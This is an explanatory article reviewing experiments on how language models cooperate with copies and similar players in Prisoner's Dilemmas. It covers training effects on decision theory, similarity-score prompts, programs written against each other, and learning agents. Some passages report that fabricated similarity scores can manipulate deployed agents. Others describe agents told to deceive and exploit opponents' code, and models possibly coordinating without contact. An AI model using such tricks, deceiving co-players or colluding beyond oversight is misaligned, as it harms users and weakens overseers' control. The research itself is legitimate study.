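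After 70 rounds of training, Kimi defected in these games, and its stated views had also changed. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name the causal theory. They also gave it 130 questions that test whether a model's attitudes fit the evidential theory, the causal theory, both or neither. Its answers to 24 questions changed from fitting only the evidential theory to fitting only the causal one, and its answers to 2 changed in the opposite direction. Only 3 of the 24 were about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, so the change extended beyond the kind of game it had trained on.

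Defecting in training doesn't by itself show that a model reasons causally. Two instances with the same learned parameters can respond differently, because each response involves chance. An evidential reasoner that knew exactly how likely it was to cooperate would therefore defect too, as in Neal's case of a known rate of cooperation. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, so would an evidential reasoner that initially considers every probability of cooperating equally likely. Cooperating instead of defecting would raise its estimate of the other's chance of cooperating only from 1/3 to 2/3, and the increase must exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be the better choice. The model's answers to the abstract questions are therefore better evidence of a change in its views than its moves are.

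The researchers tested only one model, in a setting they chose because it would produce the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train models on games so close to the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents could have a similar effect, but the pressure might be much weaker, and they have no good estimate of its size.

They also suggest that a model could resist the pressure by choosing the policy it would want every instance in its position to follow, then carrying it out. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, that policy is to cooperate every time, which leaves no defecting responses to reinforce. But if the temptation payoff is 4, the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. Some responses then defect and earn higher grades, and training can push the model towards defection again.

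## How people and language models act towards similar players

Experiments can show whether players treat similarity as a reason to cooperate, and whether they earn more when they do. These results are useful to anyone who has to predict how two people, or two AI systems, will treat each other. They don't settle which decision theory is correct, because the theories differ on what a player would have got by making the other move, which nobody observes.

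### Human players

In 1983, Hofstadter asked twenty friends to choose once between cooperating and defecting, and each person's choice was played against those of the other nineteen. The payoffs for each pairing were $5, $3, $1 and $0. Six people cooperated and fourteen defected, so each cooperator earned $15 and each defector earned $43. Each person would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

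Several defectors gave reasons that match the theorists' arguments. One had wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect the others' choices and he might as well treat them as fixed. Robert Axelrod, well known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Another defector did think the others were like him. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he assumed that about a third of the group would cooperate, and he calculated that he would earn far more against such a group by defecting. Hofstadter had hoped that a belief in similarity would lead people to cooperate, but this player used it to estimate how many people would cooperate. Once he had that estimate, he could learn nothing more about the others from his own choice.

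The cooperators could not have outscored the defectors, because everyone played everyone else. Each defector met six cooperators, while each cooperator met only the other five.

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed in 2009 that people cooperate in a one-shot game when they think the other player is similar enough to them. His threshold is the evidential one, 5/7 with Hofstadter's payoffs. He meant it as a description of what people do, not as advice. In his experiments, cooperation depended on both how similar the players felt and the game's threshold.

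Similarity can also make people kinder, which would raise cooperation even if no one reasoned about correlated choices. Kundu and colleagues mention a 2004 experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who seemed to share their birthday. A shared birthday is hardly evidence of how a stranger reasons. In Christiano's terms, it may raise K, the weight a player gives to the other's interests, while leaving C, the correlation, unchanged. We can't tell from a rise in cooperation alone which of the two has changed.

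### Language models and similarity scores

Language models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers some evidence about motives as well as choices. Before they proposed the similarity equilibrium, Kundu and colleagues tested what nine models did when they learned how similar they were to another player. Each model had to maximise its own points in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The prompt gave a percentage for how similarly the two players reasoned and reached conclusions when facing the same problem, and added that the other player could see it too. The score ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with ten responses at each step. (An earlier prompt said only that the players were "similar", and the models read that in at least three incompatible ways.)

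| Model | No mention of similarity | As the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B** | Defects | Switches sharply to full cooperation |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20** | Defects | Moves to full cooperation over several steps |
| **Qwen 3.5 27B** | Defects | Reaches full cooperation |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Defects | Peaks at 70% cooperation when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
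| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Defects | Always defects |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixes both moves | Cooperates slightly more often |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at a score of 0% and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, was the only old model tested. Each step had ten responses, so a figure like Claude Haiku's 70% could easily be off by 15 points, but its fall to zero is too large to be chance.

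The right place to switch depends on something the prompt left out, namely what the other player does when he doesn't match. Let X be the score, written as a fraction:

- **He simply defects.** Cooperating is worth 2X and defecting 1, so cooperation is better above 50%.
- **He does the opposite.** Cooperating is worth 2X and defecting 3 − 2X, so cooperation is better above 75%.

Switches between 60% and 80% don't exactly match either figure. In their reasoning, the models usually assumed that a player who didn't match would defect. But one response from Claude Haiku, at a score of 80%, compared 1.6 with 1.4, which are the expected payoffs if a player who doesn't match does the opposite of what the model does.

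A change in the payoffs separates the two assumptions more clearly. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3 and then by 7. If a player who doesn't match defects, the threshold falls to 20% and then to about 10%. If he does the opposite, it falls only to 60% and 56%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost every time from scores of between 10% and 30% upwards, which is inconsistent with the second assumption. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or by 10, which doesn't change either threshold, made no real difference. When the researchers let Gemini reason for longer, its switch to cooperation became sharp and came at about 50%, the point the similarity equilibrium predicts.

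The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated out of self-interest rather than kindness, though it may not show why they chose as they did. Another language model sorted the responses by 17 kinds of justification. In its classification, maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model at every score, and concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of responses.

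Claude Haiku went back to defecting when similarity was nearly certain. At 80%, some of its responses treated the score as the chance of a match and calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff. At 100%, a typical response was that defecting is dominant, the other player reasons identically, and both will therefore defect. GPT 5.4 mini gave the same argument, which resembles Binmore's reply to the symmetry argument. Two players who reason this way predict each other perfectly and get 1 each, while two copies of Gemini with the same similarity score get 2 each.

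Some of the models' cooperation depended on wording. When the prompt described the players as "20% different" instead of "80% similar", Gemini hardly changed, but Claude Haiku defected at every score and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. A third player also made cooperation harder. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, Claude Haiku never cooperated, DeepSeek did so at most 42% of the time, and only Gemini often cooperated at scores of 60% and above. Some of this caution is reasonable, because if each of two other players independently had a 50% chance of following a change of plan, both would follow only a quarter of the time.

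### Scores that carry no information

Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when they were told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. This is odd, because the missing score might have been low.

Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. Seven sources were published tests of subjects such as expert knowledge, moral judgement and personality, and an eighth was a set of Prisoner's Dilemmas with similarity scores. The other two were random die rolls and coin tosses. The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified agreement between random sequences as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when that score was 100%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the random scores much as they did to the others.

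Knowing that their coin tosses agree 90% of the time doesn't help two players predict each other's choices. Two copies of Gemini given that score would still choose alike, but only because they are the same model and respond to the number in the same way. If Gemini met GPT 5.4 mini with the same score, it would probably cooperate and get 0. An exploiter would therefore have an easier task than the designer of FalseKin, whose program had to belong to KinBot's family, because a high number in the prompt might be enough. Kundu and colleagues warn that invented scores could be used to manipulate deployed agents.

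They also computed real scores for the five models from 150 questions in each of four tests. Under one method, the score was usually the rate at which two models gave the same answers. Under the other, each model read the other's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own, and judged how similar they were. The models then played one another with these scores in their prompts. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each act of cooperation costs one player 1 and gives the other 2, so the average payoff minus 1 is the share of moves that were cooperative:

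| Source of the score | Cooperation when researchers measured agreement | Cooperation when models judged similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral choices** | 73% | 73% |
| **Personality questions** | 71% | 63% |
| **Newcomb-like problems** | 43% | 55% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | 2% | 62% |

The last row is the most worrying because the models' cooperation changed with their opinion of the link, although the link itself stayed the same. Their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, agreed so seldom that they almost always defected. When the same models judged similarity for themselves, they rated one another as much more alike and cooperated on 62% of moves. The first column is nearly as worrying because agreement on Newcomb-like problems produced less cooperation than agreement about personality, even though it seems more relevant to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

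The highest cooperation rate in the experiment was 80%, when models judged similarity from one another's reasoning about the personality questions. That is the rate one would expect if four of the five models always cooperated and GPT 5.4 mini always defected. If so, GPT 5.4 mini was getting a payoff of 3 from partners that had wrongly judged it to be similar to them.

### Shared reasoning or shared identity

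A model might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to reason alike, or just because the copy is "itself". Za, Panos and Čuhel tested these explanations separately in controlled experiments for *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other player's policy to be correlated with its own. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated as with a correlated copy. This counts against the idea that they simply favoured their own kind, and it matches what the evidential and logical theories recommend, since neither gives any weight to identity itself.

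The result concerns what the models believed about the link, so it doesn't show that they could recognise a real one. Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different model families in opposite directions, so the families evidently disagree about what a rational player would choose in these games. After observing a model in five to ten scenarios, the researchers could still forecast its behaviour in new scenarios moderately well, explaining about half of the variation on average.

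A model's developer is a less dependable guide to how it will play. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer was the best predictor of it. But cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A model's treatment of its successor could therefore be a very poor guide to how the successor would treat it. These figures cover many kinds of game, so they don't conflict with the near-universal defection that Kundu and colleagues found in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

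### Do more capable models reason evidentially?

Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others built a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems to measure how well a language model understands the evidential and causal theories and which it favours. They found that models that understood the theories better also tended to give more evidential answers. Anthropic used the questions in April 2026 to evaluate Claude Opus 4.7 and saw the same trend. The result is of interest, according to Anthropic's report on the model, which thezvi quotes at length in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, because models that lean towards the evidential theory might find it easier to cooperate with one another without direct contact. That could help them reach good outcomes, but it could also make some risks worse.

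The trend may not be towards evidential decision theory in particular. The questions rarely distinguish it from functional decision theory, so a trend towards the functional theory would produce almost the same graph. thezvi's post also reports that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly whether it endorses evidential decision theory.

Cooper later looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer, having set aside 16 others that also test other attitudes. She thinks the evidential and functional theories agree on 13 of the 17, so a preference for the functional theory can't explain the model's answers to those. Only two distinguish an ordinary evidential reasoner from both a functional reasoner and an evidential one who chooses policies in the updateless way. One of the 13 is a disguised version of the smoking lesion. Cooper believes both theories would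 recommend the equivalent of smoking, given the "tickle" defence, but the model chose the equivalent of quitting.

The questions she set aside show how hard it is to measure a preference for a theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will teach an agent to behave more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The benchmark counts that as a causal answer, although someone could give it without favouring the causal theory.

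The evidential and functional theories both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, so the difference between them matters little for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It matters more that training can change a model's attitudes. Training on twin dilemmas moved Kimi K2.6 towards the causal theory, so the link between capability and evidential answers may not hold after every kind of training.

### Agents that read each other's code

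A language model could also avoid estimating similarity by submitting a program and reading its opponent's. To do this well, it must be able to predict what a program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability on 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

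The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted 88% of the programs correctly. It got 84% right after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying on labels such as "tit for tat". Weaker models improved greatly when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for instance, went from 40% to 80%. All the models had more trouble predicting programs that make random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

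An accuracy of 88% would be more than enough to protect KinBot from FalseKin if errors were equally common in both directions. But none of the 239 programs was written to deceive a reader, and a program that treats an unconditional cooperator well may still exploit other players.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code. The copies then saw each other's programs and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their payoffs, some also had instructions to avoid deception and exploitation, and some had instructions to deceive where it helped.

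The agents' instructions affected the programs they wrote. Programs from deceptive agents contained the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints. Those from cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures and were the most likely to imitate the opponent directly. Yet the deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents, either in the Prisoner's Dilemma or in a game about collecting coins on a grid. This is encouraging, but much of it could be due to repetition. When an agent's program cheats, the opponent reads that program before writing its own next one. Players in a one-shot program game can't respond this way, because each writes only one program.

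A language model would avoid CliqueBot's problem with comments and spaces, because it can recognize that two differently worded programs follow the same rule. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use language models this way, as approximate interpreters of code, in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. Their method holds the opponent's program fixed while a language model repeatedly rewrites its own, guided by the payoffs and by tests of whether the code runs. It worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. The players' goals mostly align in those settings, so the results don't show what such agents would do when they could gain by defecting.

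### Agents that learn about each other during play

Most real players have neither a score nor the other player's code, so they have to rely on what the other has done. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies small neural networks that play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and choose each move based on all the earlier ones. During training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent. The simple opponent was defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they had.

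With two different training methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues traced this to a sequence of steps, which they also reproduced separately:

1. Playing against many simple opponents teaches an agent to work out its opponent's strategy within a game and adapt to it.
2. That makes the agent open to extortion. A second agent, trained only against the first, learned to behave so that the first did best by cooperating, while the second kept the larger share of the payoffs.
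3. When two extortionate agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Further training strengthens this until both cooperate.

In this explanation, an agent cooperates because its behaviour now will influence what the other does in later rounds. That link is causal, so a causal reasoner could accept every step, and similarity plays no part. Evidence about the effect of similarity would have to come from a final decision, with no later rounds to influence. Kundu and colleagues describe separate work from 2026 by Meulemans and others in which language models face such a decision and can infer from the record of earlier play how similar the other player is.

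Weis and colleagues also tried identifying each agent's opponent at the start of the game, by giving the agent either the five numbers that defined a simple opponent or a signal that the opponent was another learner. Cooperation then collapsed into mutual defection. The agents no longer had to infer their opponents' strategies from their moves, so they did not develop the adaptability that had exposed them to extortion and thus to pressure to cooperate. Training without the simple opponents also led to mutual defection. In the experiments with similarity scores, by contrast, even a meaningless label could produce cooperation.
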